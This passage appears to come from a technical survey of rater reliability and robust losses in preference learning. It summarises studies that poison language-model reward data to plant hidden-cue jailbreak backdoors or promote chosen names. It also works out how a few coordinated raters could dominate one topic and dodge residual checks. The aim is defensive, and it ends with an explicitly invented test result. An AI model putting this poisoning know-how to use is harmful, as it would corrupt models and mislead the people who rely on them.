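| Version | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on combined votes, all raters equal | 35.55% | 43.7% |
| Agreement weights only | 35.77% | 42.5% |
| Estimated answers only | 37.48% | 45.4% |
| Full RGPO | 38.30% | 46.6% |

Most of the gain came from estimating the answers, but this step also reduced the amount of data the model learned from. Treating all raters equally produced ties on 12% of the pairs, while RGPO produced ties on 29%, so RGPO trained on about a fifth fewer pairs. Some of the benefit may come simply from leaving out disputed cases. Huang and colleagues tested a related explanation by removing the pairs on which raters had said they were least confident. This gave 36.08% and 45.2%, which is below RGPO's results but achieves about half of its gain on Arena-Hard.

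The HelpSteer2 results also cast doubt on whether knowing the raters is essential. That dataset does not identify its raters, so Huang and colleagues treated each of the six label positions in the list as a rater, even though the third label on one pair may come from a different person than the third label on another. RGPO still raised DPO's adjusted win rate on Llama 3 from 28.78% to 31.82%. The researchers argue that the six positions differ systematically in how they score, so they may carry some information about real people. But improvement without real identities also fits the simpler explanation that dropping disputed pairs helps.

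RGPO's estimates also give reason for caution about accusing raters. On MultiPref, the average reliability was 0.646, with a tail below 0.4. Huang and colleagues found that the tail consisted mainly of people who had labelled very few pairs. Sparse data is less likely to explain RE-PO's tail on the same dataset, because RE-PO starts every rater at 0.9 and changes the estimate slowly. Even three updates based on labels treated as certainly wrong would lower it only to 0.66. Neither group checked whether the two methods give low estimates to the same people, a comparison that would need no new labels.

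According to Hosseini and colleagues, RAPL (Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan, 2025) estimates the reliability of each label rather than each rater, and weights the reward model's training accordingly. This suits raters who make more mistakes on difficult questions. But because the method scores each label separately, it doesn't accumulate evidence against a rater over many labels, which is the main reason to track raters.

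### Whether the estimates and the reward improve each other

The experiments cover different parts of the original argument for joint learning, that residuals expose bad raters and that better detection and better prediction reinforce each other:

| Test | Distinct raters | Known bad raters | Did the method identify them? | Did the result improve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoRaEM, original crowds | 4,091 and 624 people | none | cannot be checked | slightly |
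| BoRaEM, injected raters | the same people plus up to 80% more | random, position-biased, malicious | not reported | substantially |
| TriTrust-PBRL, control | 4 or 5 simulated | random, opposed | yes | substantially, with an opposed rater |
| RE-PO, main test | 1 virtual | none | not applicable | yes |
| RE-PO, recovery test | 1 or 2 simulated | one with added errors | yes | not reported |
| RE-PO, MultiPref | 227 people | none | cannot be checked | yes |
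| RGPO, MultiPref | 227 people | none | cannot be checked | mostly |

Only TriTrust-PBRL reports results on both identifying bad raters and learning a reward in the same runs. On Sweep-Into, the raters' trust values separated early in training, with the opposed rater's below zero, and the robot then learned the task. This is good evidence that residuals can identify simulated bad raters and that using the trust values produces a better reward.

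The results are weaker evidence for the feedback between the reward model and the trust estimates, because an early, one-off estimate of trust might have done just as well. In the offline tests behind the majority results, an opposed rater's trust reached its final level within the first few dozen of 400 training steps, so later improvements in the reward did little to help identify such raters. Hosseini and colleagues did not test a version that estimated trust once and then held it fixed.

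RE-PO and RGPO offer a rough comparison on real raters, since RE-PO keeps updating reliabilities from the model's predictions and RGPO fixes them before training. Both used MultiPref, Llama 3 and DPO:

| Method | Gain in adjusted win rate | Gain in raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| RE-PO, updated during training | 4.4 points | 5.1 points |
| RGPO, fixed before training | 2.75 points | 1.2 points |

RE-PO's larger gains are consistent with the idea that feedback from the model helps. But RE-PO trained on individual labels and could discount each one separately, whereas RGPO combined the votes into one answer per pair and dropped the ties. Either difference could account for the gap. Running RE-PO on MultiPref again with each rater's reliability frozen after the first pass would test the feedback directly.

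## Raters who corrupt only selected labels

The simulated bad raters in the control experiments behaved the same way on every pair. A rater who lies on one topic and labels honestly everywhere else is harder to find, because a single reliability number averages the false labels with the honest ones. An attacker with a specific aim has good reason to choose this strategy, called targeted corruption.

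### Twenty reversed labels in a thousand

Suppose a rater gives 1,000 labels and normally agrees with the reward model on 75% of them. The rater then reverses 20 labels on one topic. Honest labels would have matched the model on 15 of those pairs, but the reversed labels match on only 5. Total agreement falls from 750 labels to 740, or 74%. The standard error of an agreement rate over 1,000 labels is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 1000), or 1.4 points, so chance alone could easily produce a drop this small. By the earlier formula, detecting a one-point drop takes about 7,700 labels.

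If the preference model gives its favoured response a 75% chance on every pair, the flip-probability model puts this rater's η at 0.98, which is correct because the rater reported honestly on 98% of the pairs. But the method applies 0.98 to all of the rater's labels, so the 20 false ones count almost in full.

The evidence is much clearer within the topic. An honest rater who agrees with the model 75% of the time would match it on 5 or fewer of 20 pairs about four times in a million. A builder who knew which topic to check, and whose model was right about it, would easily find this rater.

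In a shilling profile, plausible filler ratings similarly hide the false rating of the target item. False ratings are easier to spot when they are given in stars, though, because we can measure how far each one is from the prediction. Suppose a user's squared error normally averages 1, and 20 of the user's 1,000 ratings miss by three stars. The average rises to 1.16, which is about 3.6 standard errors if the ordinary errors follow a bell curve. The 20 reversed preference labels moved agreement by only 0.7 standard errors.

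Producing filler is also more work for a dishonest labeller than for a bot, which can copy each item's average rating. The labeller must make 980 honest comparisons or hand them to a language model. On the other hand, a shop can list everyone who rated a given product, while a builder must decide what counts as a topic before checking who labelled it.

Hosseini and colleagues tested raters who reverse only some of their labels. They simulated three reliable raters and one who reversed each label with a probability of 25% or 50%. When training started from zero, the learned reward pointed in the right direction in all 200 runs at each setting. The learned trust in the unreliable rater ended near zero at 50%. At 25%, it dipped below zero, then settled at a mildly positive value.

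Those are reasonable averages, and they did no harm because the reversals were scattered across the rater's pairs and largely cancelled out. A rater who concentrated the same number of reversals on one subject could end up with similar trust, but the false labels would all push that subject's scores in the same direction. Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that one trust value per rater cannot capture reliability that varies with context.

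### When false labels are the local majority

A crowd can have a reliable majority overall without having one on every topic. Suppose 90 honest raters give 2 labels each on a topic, and 10 corrupt raters give 20 each. The corrupt raters are a tenth of the crowd but supply 200 of the topic's 380 labels. If every pair has an obvious answer, wrong labels outnumber right ones by 200 to 180. If all raters judge correctly only 75% of the time and the corrupt ones reverse their judgements, wrong labels still outnumber right ones by 195 to 185.

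With one reliability number per rater, the 200 to 180 split leads the reward model to assign the false answer about a 53% chance of being preferred. The loop does little to change this, because both groups' reliability estimates depend mostly on their labels on other topics. A developer who selects the highest-scoring response will still pick the false answer, however small its lead.

Estimating reliability separately for this topic makes the outcome far worse. In the table, the flip-probability model starts everyone at 0.9 and treats all the topic's pairs alike. Each round updates the reliabilities and the fitted preference from the previous round's values:

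| Round | 0 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted chance that the false answer is better | 53% | 56% | 66% | 86% | 99.9% |
| Topic reliability of corrupt raters | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Topic reliability of honest raters | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.00 |

By the tenth round, the method treats every honest label on the topic as an error and counts it in reverse. Finer reliability estimates amplify whichever side supplies more labels on a topic. If the honest side had supplied 200 labels and the corrupt side 180, the method would have reversed the corrupt labels instead.

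Ten raters can supply half of a topic's labels only if they have some control over what they label. If the platform assigned pairs at random, they would supply about a tenth. Raters have that control when they write their own prompts, as they did for PRISM.

### How much corruption changes a model

Several studies have measured the effect of corrupt preference data, but most model labels rather than raters. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) assumes that the attacker is a rater who writes prompts and labels the responses, and simulates this by altering part of an existing dataset. *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) also assumes dishonest raters, but its attacker sees the whole dataset and chooses which of its labels to flip, which an individual rater could not normally do.

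The other two main studies assume corrupt data without saying that a rater produced them. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) adds new comparisons to public datasets, while *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) alters existing ones. In both, the attacker can supply new response text as well as choose the wrong response.

| Study | Share corrupted | Reward model's accuracy on ordinary pairs | Main effect |
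|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | 0.5% | 73.1% before, 74.5% after | accuracy falls from 73.3% to 42.5% when a hidden cue is present |
| Rando and Tramèr | 5% | 73.1% before, 74.4% after | with the cue, accuracy falls to 28.2% and the trained model gives harmful answers |
| Wang and colleagues | 5% | 69.9% before, 69.0% after | answers are longer than the clean model's on 73% of prompts |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | 1% or 4.6% | unchanged to within 0.1 points | the trained model promotes or criticises a chosen name in 18 of 24 cases |
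| Fu and colleagues | 3% | no separate reward model | mentions of a chosen name rise by 1 to 82 points, depending on the model |

Accuracy on ordinary pairs hardly changed in any of the three studies that trained a reward model, so a builder who checks only that figure would see no sign of the corrupted labels.

In Rando and Tramèr's experiment, 0.5% of the data was 212 labels. The average MultiPref rater gave about 180, so one or two people could give enough false labels to corrupt such a reward model. Changing the language model trained on its scores was much harder. The general attack needed about 5%, or roughly 2,100 labels. An attack confined to one harmful subject worked at 3%, with little effect on other subjects. Rando and Tramèr suggest that training in two stages protects the final model, because an attacker can mislabel responses for the reward model but cannot choose what the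 language model writes later. Their set-up had no checks for adversarial labels and used the same prompts in both stages.

These thresholds don't apply directly to other training methods. According to *SAFER* (2025), Pathmanathan and colleagues planted harmful behaviour through DPO by poisoning as little as 0.5% of the preference data. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) poisoned 10% with DPO and found that the text the models wrote only partly reflected the preference they had learned.

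The effect also depends on the model. Fu and colleagues tested 22 models and found that larger ones were not consistently less vulnerable. In the Qwen-2.5 family, the average effect was 8 points for the smallest model, 78 for the 14-billion-parameter model, and 54 for the 32-billion-parameter model. The study also reports a log-linear relationship between the share of corrupt data and the effect.

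Whether attackers can get into a labelling workforce is a separate question. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025), which studies attacks on image generators, assumes they can, but its researchers could not verify this. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) assumes only that someone can flip labels in a finished dataset. Its researchers point out that such an attacker can't create new comparisons and that the effect of a flip on the trained model is hard to predict.

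### Defences in the poisoning studies

Wang and colleagues removed the 5% of training labels with the highest loss, which amounts to applying the residual rule to single labels. This reversed about two fifths of the increase in answer length, but the share of harmful answers rose from 9.9% to 12.0%, compared with 7.4% for a model trained on clean data. The filter probably discarded some honest labels that mattered for safety.

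It also missed many of the false ones, as expected, because Wang and colleagues' attack favours pairs that a clean reward model scores almost equally, where a reversed label has an unremarkable residual. When they removed this restriction, answers became even longer, but the reward model's safety accuracy fell to 65.8% and harmful answers rose to 16.7%. The restriction therefore makes the attack weaker as well as less visible.

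Baumgärtner and colleagues judge detection ineffective against their attack because the added responses closely resemble the originals. A clean reward model worked better. Even when a language model trained on corrupt examples generated the candidates, the reward model selected few of the promoted answers until they made up most of the candidates. The researchers recommend getting the reward model's data from a trusted source, or at least from a different source than the data used to train the language model beforehand.

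### Whether residuals would expose the raters

These studies count corrupt labels, but a defence based on raters also depends on how many people share the work. Suppose a tenth of the raters are corrupt and everyone gives the same number of labels. To corrupt 5% of the data, each corrupt rater must then falsify half of their own labels. The next table uses Rando and Tramèr's accuracies for their smaller reward model as estimates of how often a rater would agree with it:

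| Corrupt labels overall | Corrupt share of each corrupt rater's labels | Corrupt rater's agreement with a clean model | Corrupt rater's agreement with the poisoned model | Honest rater's agreement with the poisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 70.8% | 73.7% | 74.5% |
| 3% | 30% | 59.2% | 70.4% | 74.1% |
| 5% | 50% | 49.9% | 73.1% | 74.4% |

A clean model would easily expose the raters in the bottom row, because they agree with it no more often than chance. The poisoned model has learned to associate the cue with their false labels, and no honest label contradicts this pattern because no honest rater uses the cue. It therefore predicts the false labels almost as well as honest ones, and the gap of 1.3 points is about one standard error over 1,000 labels.

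Joint learning would have to lower these raters' weights before the model learned their pattern of corruption, as with memorised labels. The alternative is to judge them with an out-of-fold model trained without any of the group's labels.

With a clean model, an attacker at least has to recruit more people. If each corrupt rater falsified only 2% of their labels, as in the first example, corrupting 5% of the data would be impossible even if every rater took part. Corrupting 0.5% would require a quarter of the raters.

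### Reliability that varies by topic

An obvious remedy is to let a rater's reliability depend on the subject. *Modeling Annotator Expertise*, an early paper on classification with unreliable annotators, models raters who can be accurate on some inputs and inaccurate on others. *Modelling Instance-Level Annotator Reliability for Natural Language Labelling Tasks* (2019) estimates a separate reliability for every rater on every item. In a test that included narrow experts, random raters and adversaries, its reliability estimates for the narrow experts were generally particularly high in their own fields.

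*The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) shows how much this could help in reward learning. The paper simulates four teachers, each good at judging a different range of robot behaviour. Choosing the best teacher for each comparison, instead of a random one, raised the final score from 259 to 890 on a walking task. The score rose from 396 to 756 on a pole-balancing task, but results there varied so much over five runs that the gain is less certain.

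The algorithm had access to each teacher's true expertise, which a builder would have to estimate. Daniels-Koch and Freedman leave this estimation to future work and say their preliminary investigation suggests it is challenging. Their teachers were also honest specialists, at worst uninformative outside their own fields. If the estimates were wrong, an algorithm that chooses the apparent expert could rely on a corrupt rater for a whole topic.

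Czempin and colleagues do estimate expertise. As Hosseini and colleagues describe it, their method multiplies the score difference by a coefficient that can vary with context but cannot fall below zero. Their main setting assumes that no rater is adversarial. This floor would stop the model from inverting honest raters' labels on a topic where most raters lied, but the model could still ignore those labels.

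Checking raters topic by topic takes many labels, but this is manageable for raters who label a lot. Suppose 100 raters each give 20 labels on each of 50 topics, and the builder flags anyone who agrees with the model on 7 or fewer of the 20. If the model is right, this catches 90% of raters who reverse their judgements on a topic, and wrongly flags an honest rater on a topic about once in 5,000 checks. But each rater has to give 1,000 labels, spread evenly across the topics. The builder could not judge the 90 honest raters in the earlier example this way, because they gave only 2 labels each.

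The rule penalises specialists much more when the model is wrong. Suppose most raters share a medical misconception, and the reward model has learned to prefer answers that repeat it. A doctor who chooses the correct answer 90% of the time will agree with the model on about 2 pairs in 20. Someone who reversed their labels on a topic the model understood would agree on about 5 in 20. The doctor's residual would be worse than the dishonest rater's, so a stricter cut-off would not help.

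Trusted labels from the topic can show who is right. At the earlier figure of 15 per topic, 50 topics would need 750 trusted labels, compared with 100,000 from the crowd. So when a rater scores low on one topic, it is better to check a few of their labels than to invert them all. The check still depends on the builder's list of topics, which will not include a hidden cue that appears across many subjects.

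### Limits on one rater's share of a topic

A platform can also apply the cap suggested for new accounts to every rater's labels on a topic. In the earlier example, counting at most 2 labels per rater on the topic would cut the corrupt labels from 200 to 20, against 180 honest ones. An attacker would then need 91 accounts to regain the majority. The cap has to be tight, because a limit of 5% of a topic's labels per rater would still let ten corrupt raters supply half of them.

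Tight caps discard much of the experts' work. Suppose five specialists who are right 90% of the time give 40 labels each on a topic, and 100 other raters who are right 65% of the time give 2 each. A cap of 5 labels per rater removes 175 of the specialists' 200 labels, even though nobody suspects them of anything, and lowers the average accuracy of the reward model's training labels from 77.5% to 67.8%. A builder could exempt people whose expertise has been confirmed in another way, such as by a professional qualification.

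Controlling who labels what may be cheaper. In the dataset that Rando and Tramèr used, the person who wrote a prompt also chose between the responses. They note that one rater could write the prompt and another rank the responses. If prompts were assigned at random, a corrupt tenth of the raters would label only about a tenth of the prompts they wrote, and honest raters would label the rest. Most prompts containing a hidden cue would then have honest labels, which would remove the false pattern that the poisoned reward model learned.

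This takes no extra labels, but raters will sometimes judge questions they don't fully understand, and specialists will see fewer questions from their own field. It also doesn't suit a chat service that collects preferences from users about their own conversations.

### Finding coordinated groups

Caps and random assignment both weaken as an attacker gains more accounts. A builder can also look for groups by checking whether some raters agree more often than independent people would. Accounts following the same script agree on every pair. Honest raters who are right 75% of the time agree on only 62.5% of pairs, as before, so two of them would agree on all of 20 pairs they both labelled about 8 times in 100,000. A crowd of 100 has 4,950 possible sets of two raters, so the builder should expect fewer than one false alarm.

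The shared pairs have to come from the targeted topic, because the group labels other topics normally. If 100 raters each judge 20 pairs, one topic takes 2,000 labels. Covering 50 topics takes 100,000, as many as all 100 raters produce at 1,000 labels each. Most builders could afford this only for a few sensitive subjects.

Specialists can look coordinated because they know the answers. Two experts who are each right 95% of the time agree on 90.5% of comparisons, and they have a 14% chance of agreeing on all 20 comparisons they share. In a crowd of 100 such experts, about 670 pairs of experts would trigger a false alarm.

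Shared mistakes are better evidence of coordination. If two of these experts make errors independently, they will both choose the wrong answer on only one pair in 400, whereas accounts following the same script will do so on every pair where the script is wrong. To count shared mistakes, the builder needs trusted answers to the 20 pairs. Experts who learned the same outdated advice would still look suspicious, because they would make the same mistakes.

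The test also assumes that the accounts copy one another. If corrupt raters each reverse their own judgement, they agree with one another on 62.5% of pairs, just as honest raters do. The only difference is that corrupt and honest raters agree with each other on 37.5% of pairs. Detecting that gap at two standard errors takes about 15 shared pairs for each comparison. Even then, the builder needs a trusted answer to know which group is honest.

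## Testing the defence before relying on it

Agreement checks, caps and reliability estimates all depend on assumptions about how raters behave, which a builder can't confirm from the labels of an unknown crowd. A builder can instead plant known corrupt raters in real data and compare the full defence with simpler ones.

### Five versions trained on the same labels

The comparison uses five versions, or arms, of one reward model. They share the labels, the starting model and the number of training steps.

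| Arm | How it treats raters | What its gain over the previous arm measures |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | every label counts in full | (starting point) |
| Robust loss | discounts doubtful labels but ignores who gave them | protection available without identities |
| Frozen reliabilities | estimates each rater once, then trains with those values fixed | value of knowing the raters |
| Joint learning | keeps updating the reliabilities during training | value of the loop |
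| Oracle | knows what the builder planted | damage that a better defence could still repair |

The frozen arm restarts training from the original model, with each rater's reliability fixed at the value joint learning reached after one pass through the data. Both arms should use the same loss formula, so that they differ only in whether the reliabilities keep changing.

For random and opposed raters, the oracle needs only each rater's true reliability. A selective rater's overall reliability doesn't show which labels are false, so for these raters the oracle should be told which labels are false and restore the true ones.

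If the reward model and the reliabilities reinforce each other, joint learning should beat the frozen version on clean held-out pairs, and the out-of-fold residuals of corrupt and honest raters should move further apart with each round. If accuracy improves but the residuals don't move further apart, joint learning is probably helping in some other way, such as by discounting individual labels. If neither happens, the builder can use the frozen version, which is easier to audit.

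Detecting a small difference in accuracy between two arms requires a large test set. If the arms disagree on a share d of n test pairs, the difference in their accuracy has a standard error of about √(d/n). With 2,000 pairs and disagreement on 5% of them, the standard error is half a percentage point, so a gap of less than one point is weak evidence of a real difference. Random seeds add further variation, so every arm should run on the same set of seeds.

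### Losses that ignore who gave the label

Joint learning has to outperform more than equal weighting of raters, because several losses resist bad labels without using rater identities. These losses differ in how strongly a label pulls on the model's scores when it contradicts them. Let z be the model's score for the response the rater chose minus its score for the other response, and let p = σ(z) be the probability the model gives to the rater's choice. In ordinary training, the pull is 1 − p.

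Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that every label has the same known chance ε of being reversed. With L(z) = −log σ(z) as the ordinary loss, theirs is

[(1 − ε) L(z) − ε L(−z)] / (1 − 2ε)

This equals the loss on clean labels when averaged over the random reversals. At ε = 0.2, for example, the two terms have weights of 4/3 and −1/3, so the unwanted parts cancel exactly when 80% of labels are right and 20% are reversed.

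The cancellation works only on average. The formula adds a constant ε/(1 − 2ε) to every label's pull, so each false label pulls harder than before, and the correct labels have to outweigh it. On a topic where 80% of the labels are false, setting ε = 0.1 makes the fitted probability of the false answer 87.5%. The loss also has no lower limit, so with one label per pair, a network that memorises the labels can keep reducing it by widening the score gaps forever. The proof avoids this by assuming bounded parameters, and a builder could do the same by limiting the gaps.

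Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, treat bad labels as rare outliers. Their method, R3M, gives each label i its own correction δ_i, so that the probability of the reported choice becomes σ(z_i + δ_i), and charges a penalty of λ|δ_i|. For a fixed reward model, the best correction is

δ_i = max(log(1/λ − 1) − z_i, 0)

Whenever this is above zero, the label's pull is λ. R3M therefore caps the influence of each preference label, as Huber's loss does for each rating. The cap also disadvantages honest minorities. If raters split 70 to 30 on a kind of pair, a cap of 0.5 moves the fitted split to 79 to 21.

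Hölder-DPO, which Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025) introduced in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, goes further and lets the influence of an extreme label vanish. It minimises the average of

−(1 + γ) p^γ + γ p^(1+γ)

where γ sets how strongly it discounts unlikely labels. The pull is proportional to p^γ (1 − p)², which approaches zero when the model is sure that the label is wrong. The next table shows each pull relative to the same method's pull on a tied pair:

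| Lead of the chosen response | Ordinary loss | Robust DPO, ε = 0.2 | R3M, λ = 0.5 | Hölder-DPO, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −2 | 1.76 | 1.46 | 1 | 0.18 |
| −4 | 1.96 | 1.58 | 1 | 0.005 |

Hölder-DPO gives the best protection against false labels on clear pairs that the model already gets right. If the model is wrong about a pair, honest corrections have almost no effect, as in the flip-probability model. Fujisawa and colleagues assume that a correct model would give false labels negligible probability. An attacker who reverses labels on close pairs breaks that assumption.

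*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) proposes a loss with a separate flip probability for each example. The method treats single labels similarly to RE-PO, but it doesn't keep a running record of each rater.

### How the robust losses compare

Each method did well in its inventors' experiments. Chowdhury and colleagues trained a model to write positive film reviews after randomly reversing 40% of the preference labels. With an ordinary reward model, the reviews earned an average true reward of 0.78. The corrected loss raised this to 0.94, close to the 0.99 achieved with clean labels.

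Bukharin and colleagues tried a harsher kind of corruption on simulated robots, reversing the labels on the pairs with the largest differences in true reward. They report returns as a share of what a robot earns when it trains on the true reward. On a running task with 6.25% of labels reversed, ordinary training reached 0.94 and R3M reached 0.90. With 25% reversed, ordinary training fell to 0.09 and R3M to 0.21. R3M did better at 25%, but neither robot had learned to run properly. The researchers chose settings by the policy's return, which a builder can't measure without the true reward. In the five-arm test, every arm should get the same number of tuning runs, judged on data kept out of the final comparison.

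Later comparisons are less favourable to robust DPO. Fujisawa and colleagues reversed 40% of the labels in a multilingual dialogue dataset and trained NeMo, a 12-billion-parameter model. Cao and colleagues included both losses in their main test of RE-PO, which added no false labels. The figures are win rates, with different opponents in the two studies, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful:

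| Test | Plain DPO | Robust DPO | Hölder-DPO | RE-PO, one virtual rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeMo, 40% reversed | 60.2% | 59.9% | 64.7% | not tested |
| Mistral, no added errors | 28.5% | 28.1% | 30.1% | 35.5% |
| Llama 3, no added errors | 40.8% | 37.3% | 39.3% | 44.1% |

Robust DPO came last in all three tests. RE-PO, run without rater identities, came first in both tests that included it, so RE-PO with a single shared reliability is the best choice for the second arm. If the joint arm is RE-PO with a reliability for each rater, the two arms differ only in whether they use rater identities. On MultiPref, Cao and colleagues compared RE-PO only with plain DPO.

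### Guarantees under random and deliberate corruption

For a simplified class of models, Chowdhury and colleagues prove that their method's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of labels n grows, even when some labels are reversed at random. They also prove that reversing a fraction ε of the labels multiplies the error by about 1/(1 − 2ε). Matching the accuracy of clean data therefore takes about 2.8 times as many labels when 20% are reversed, and 25 times as many when 40% are.

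More data does not help in the same way against an attacker who chooses which labels to corrupt. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) considers an attacker who can inspect the whole dataset and alter any share ε of it, including the responses. The paper's algorithm fits a reward, sets aside the worst-fitting share ε of the labels, refits on the rest, and repeats. It then chooses behaviour that should do well even if the estimated reward is somewhat wrong.

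The upper bound on the shortfall from the best behaviour depends on how well the data cover the relevant kinds of response. If the comparisons vary in every relevant direction, the bound is roughly proportional to ε, the corrupt share of labels. Under two weaker conditions, it is proportional to √ε or to ε^¼. Cutting corruption from 1% to 0.01% would therefore reduce the bound by a factor of 100, 10 or about 3, respectively. Collecting more labels with the same corrupt share doesn't bring the bound to zero in any of these cases. A topic with few labels is poorly covered almost by definition, so this is consistent with the earlier arithmetic about which topics an attacker should target.

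These results assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, which isn't true of a neural reward model. They also treat each label separately, without using the rater's identity.

Bukharin and colleagues prove that the squared error of R3M's reward is of the order (s + m)/n, where s of the n labels are corrupt and m is the number of scores to learn. Corruption therefore does little harm while s is smaller than m. If attackers always control 5% of the labels, however, s/n stays at 0.05 however many labels the builder collects. The theorem also sets the penalty so high that, by the published objective, every correction δ_i is zero. The theorem therefore applies equally to ordinary training, and the case for using R3M instead rests on experiments.

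### Planting the corruption

It is best to alter the labels of existing raters, since this preserves who labelled what and how often. The original crowd may contain bad raters too, so the oracle knows only about the planted ones. Five kinds of corruption cover most of the failures:

| Planted raters | How to make them | What they test |
|---|---|---|
| Random | replace labels with coin flips | whether noise loses influence |
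| Opposed | reverse every label | inversion and the choice of sign |
| Selective | reverse labels on one topic only | whether an honest record hides lies |
| Coordinated | give several raters the same script for a topic | whether a group can become a local majority |
| Adapted | let an attacker tune the lies against the defence | whether protection survives publication |

Shejole and colleagues set a good example for the sweep by averaging their results over ten random draws of the artificial raters and ten random starting points. A builder who replaces real raters with artificial ones could test shares of 0%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 60%. The run at 0% measures how much worse the defence makes the model when nobody is cheating, and the run at 60% should fail for opposed raters unless trusted labels fix the sign. For selective and coordinated raters, the important quantity is their share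 of the topic's labels, which needs a separate sweep.

Someone given the code and a separate sample of the crowd can play the part of an adapted attacker. They can vary the number of accounts, the proportion of honest labels, the choice between close and clear pairs, and how much the accounts differ. They might also label honestly at first and start lying once the reliabilities have settled. The real test then uses the strategy that does the most damage to the chosen topic. Each arm needs an attack tuned against it, because an attack designed for joint learning could make the frozen arm look safer than it is.

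The builder should also include a minority of honest raters whose preferences differ from the majority's. For example, 15 raters could consistently choose the shorter response whenever the lengths differ greatly. If the defence treats them as corrupt, it has a fault that the test would miss if all honest raters had the same preferences.

### What to measure

The test needs to measure overall accuracy on clean held-out pairs, but the poisoning studies found that this can stay level while an attack succeeds. The test therefore also needs to measure accuracy on the targeted topic separately, with enough trusted pairs for the result to be meaningful.

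A test of detection needs to measure recall as well as precision. When Fujisawa and colleagues reversed 40% of the film-review labels, Hölder-DPO with γ = 2 flagged about 24% of all labels, and 93% of those were false, but it found only 55% of the false labels. With γ = 6, precision fell to 83% while recall rose to 86%. Precision matters more if the builder uses the flags to dismiss raters, and recall matters more if the builder only uses them to lower weights.

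Reading the pairs that the method removes is also useful. Hölder-DPO estimated that a quarter of the labels were wrong in a widely used dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. Fujisawa and colleagues found that many of the removed pairs involved requests that a model should refuse but both responses answered. Removing the flagged pairs improved win rates, but a builder who cares about refusals would want to check those prompts separately.

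Dividing the honest minority's average weight by that of other honest raters shows how much the defence reduces the minority's influence for having different tastes. A value of 0.5 means that the defence has halved it.

Finally, the builder should train a language model on each reward, or at least use each reward to pick the best of many candidate responses, and have trusted people judge the results.

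### A hypothetical result

In this invented example, a crowd of 100 raters includes 10 who answer at random, 10 who lie only about medicine doses, and 15 honest raters who prefer short answers. The liars supply slightly more than half of the labels on doses, and the defence estimates each rater's reliability separately for each topic. The test set has 10,000 pairs, 200 of them about doses.

| Arm (hypothetical) | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on doses | Corrupt raters among those accused | Relative weight of honest minority | Sound dose answers after training |
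|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 71.0% | 48% | none accused | 1.00 | 52% |
| Robust loss | 71.6% | 47% | none accused | 0.90 | 51% |
| Frozen reliabilities | 73.2% | 43% | 9 of 11 | 0.81 | 44% |
| Joint learning | 73.9% | 31% | 10 of 13 | 0.55 | 18% |
| Oracle | 75.4% | 72% | 20 of 20 | 1.00 | 83% |

Overall accuracy alone would favour joint learning, which closes two thirds of the gap between equal weights and the oracle. The loop also seems to work, since joint learning beats the frozen arm by 0.7 points, or about three standard errors if the two arms disagree on 5% of the test pairs.

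The same loop lowered accuracy on doses by 12 points. Lying raters supplied a narrow majority of the labels on that topic, and the loop amplified it. Compared with equal weights, accuracy on doses fell by 17 points, but the topic is only 2% of the test set, so overall accuracy fell by a third of a point. After training, fewer than one in five answers about doses were sound.

The accusations add to the problem. Ten are correct, all against random raters, and three are false, all against people who like short answers. None is against a liar, which the 77% precision does not show.

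This builder shouldn't deploy the joint version as it stands. A sensible next step would be to cap each rater's labels on doses, collect trusted labels for that topic, and run all five arms again. If joint learning still does worse than the frozen arm on doses, it is too risky for that topic, even if it improves the average.

### Warning signs in operation

Once the system is running, there is no oracle, but some failures leave traces in the weights and residuals.

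The weights can collapse onto a few raters. The effective number of raters is (Σw)² / Σw², where w is each rater's weight, or the absolute value of their trust. If 10 of 100 raters have a weight of 1 and the other 90 have 0.05, the effective number is about 21. The builder should also compute this by topic, because the overall number can be high even when one topic depends on two people. With signed trust, it also helps to check that the raw values aren't growing without limit.

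If most trust values change sign together between two training runs, and the scores reverse as well, the runs have probably reached the two mirror-image fits. A few trusted pairs will show which is right. If only one group of raters changes sign, the likely cause is too few shared pairs linking that group to the rest. The TriTrust-PBRL algorithm of Hosseini and colleagues has an optional limit on how far each rater's trust can move in one step. This would slow a reversal and make it easier to notice, but it can't show which direction is correct.

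Training residuals near zero are a sign that the model has memorised its labels. If raters are as inconsistent as the PRISM-X participants, a model that matches 98% of their training labels has almost certainly learned their mistakes. The builder should compare the training residuals with out-of-fold residuals and stop updating the reliabilities if the gap keeps growing.

Results that depend on the seed are easy to miss because an average hides them. In one of Bukharin and colleagues' tests with a hopping robot, R3M's average return over ten seeds was 0.29, with a standard deviation of 0.43. With that much variation, the average is a poor guide to the single run a builder deploys. It is safer to check the worst seed as well as the mean, and to compare each rater's estimated reliability across seeds. If a rater is above the cut-off in some runs and below it in others, the data don't support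 accusing that rater.
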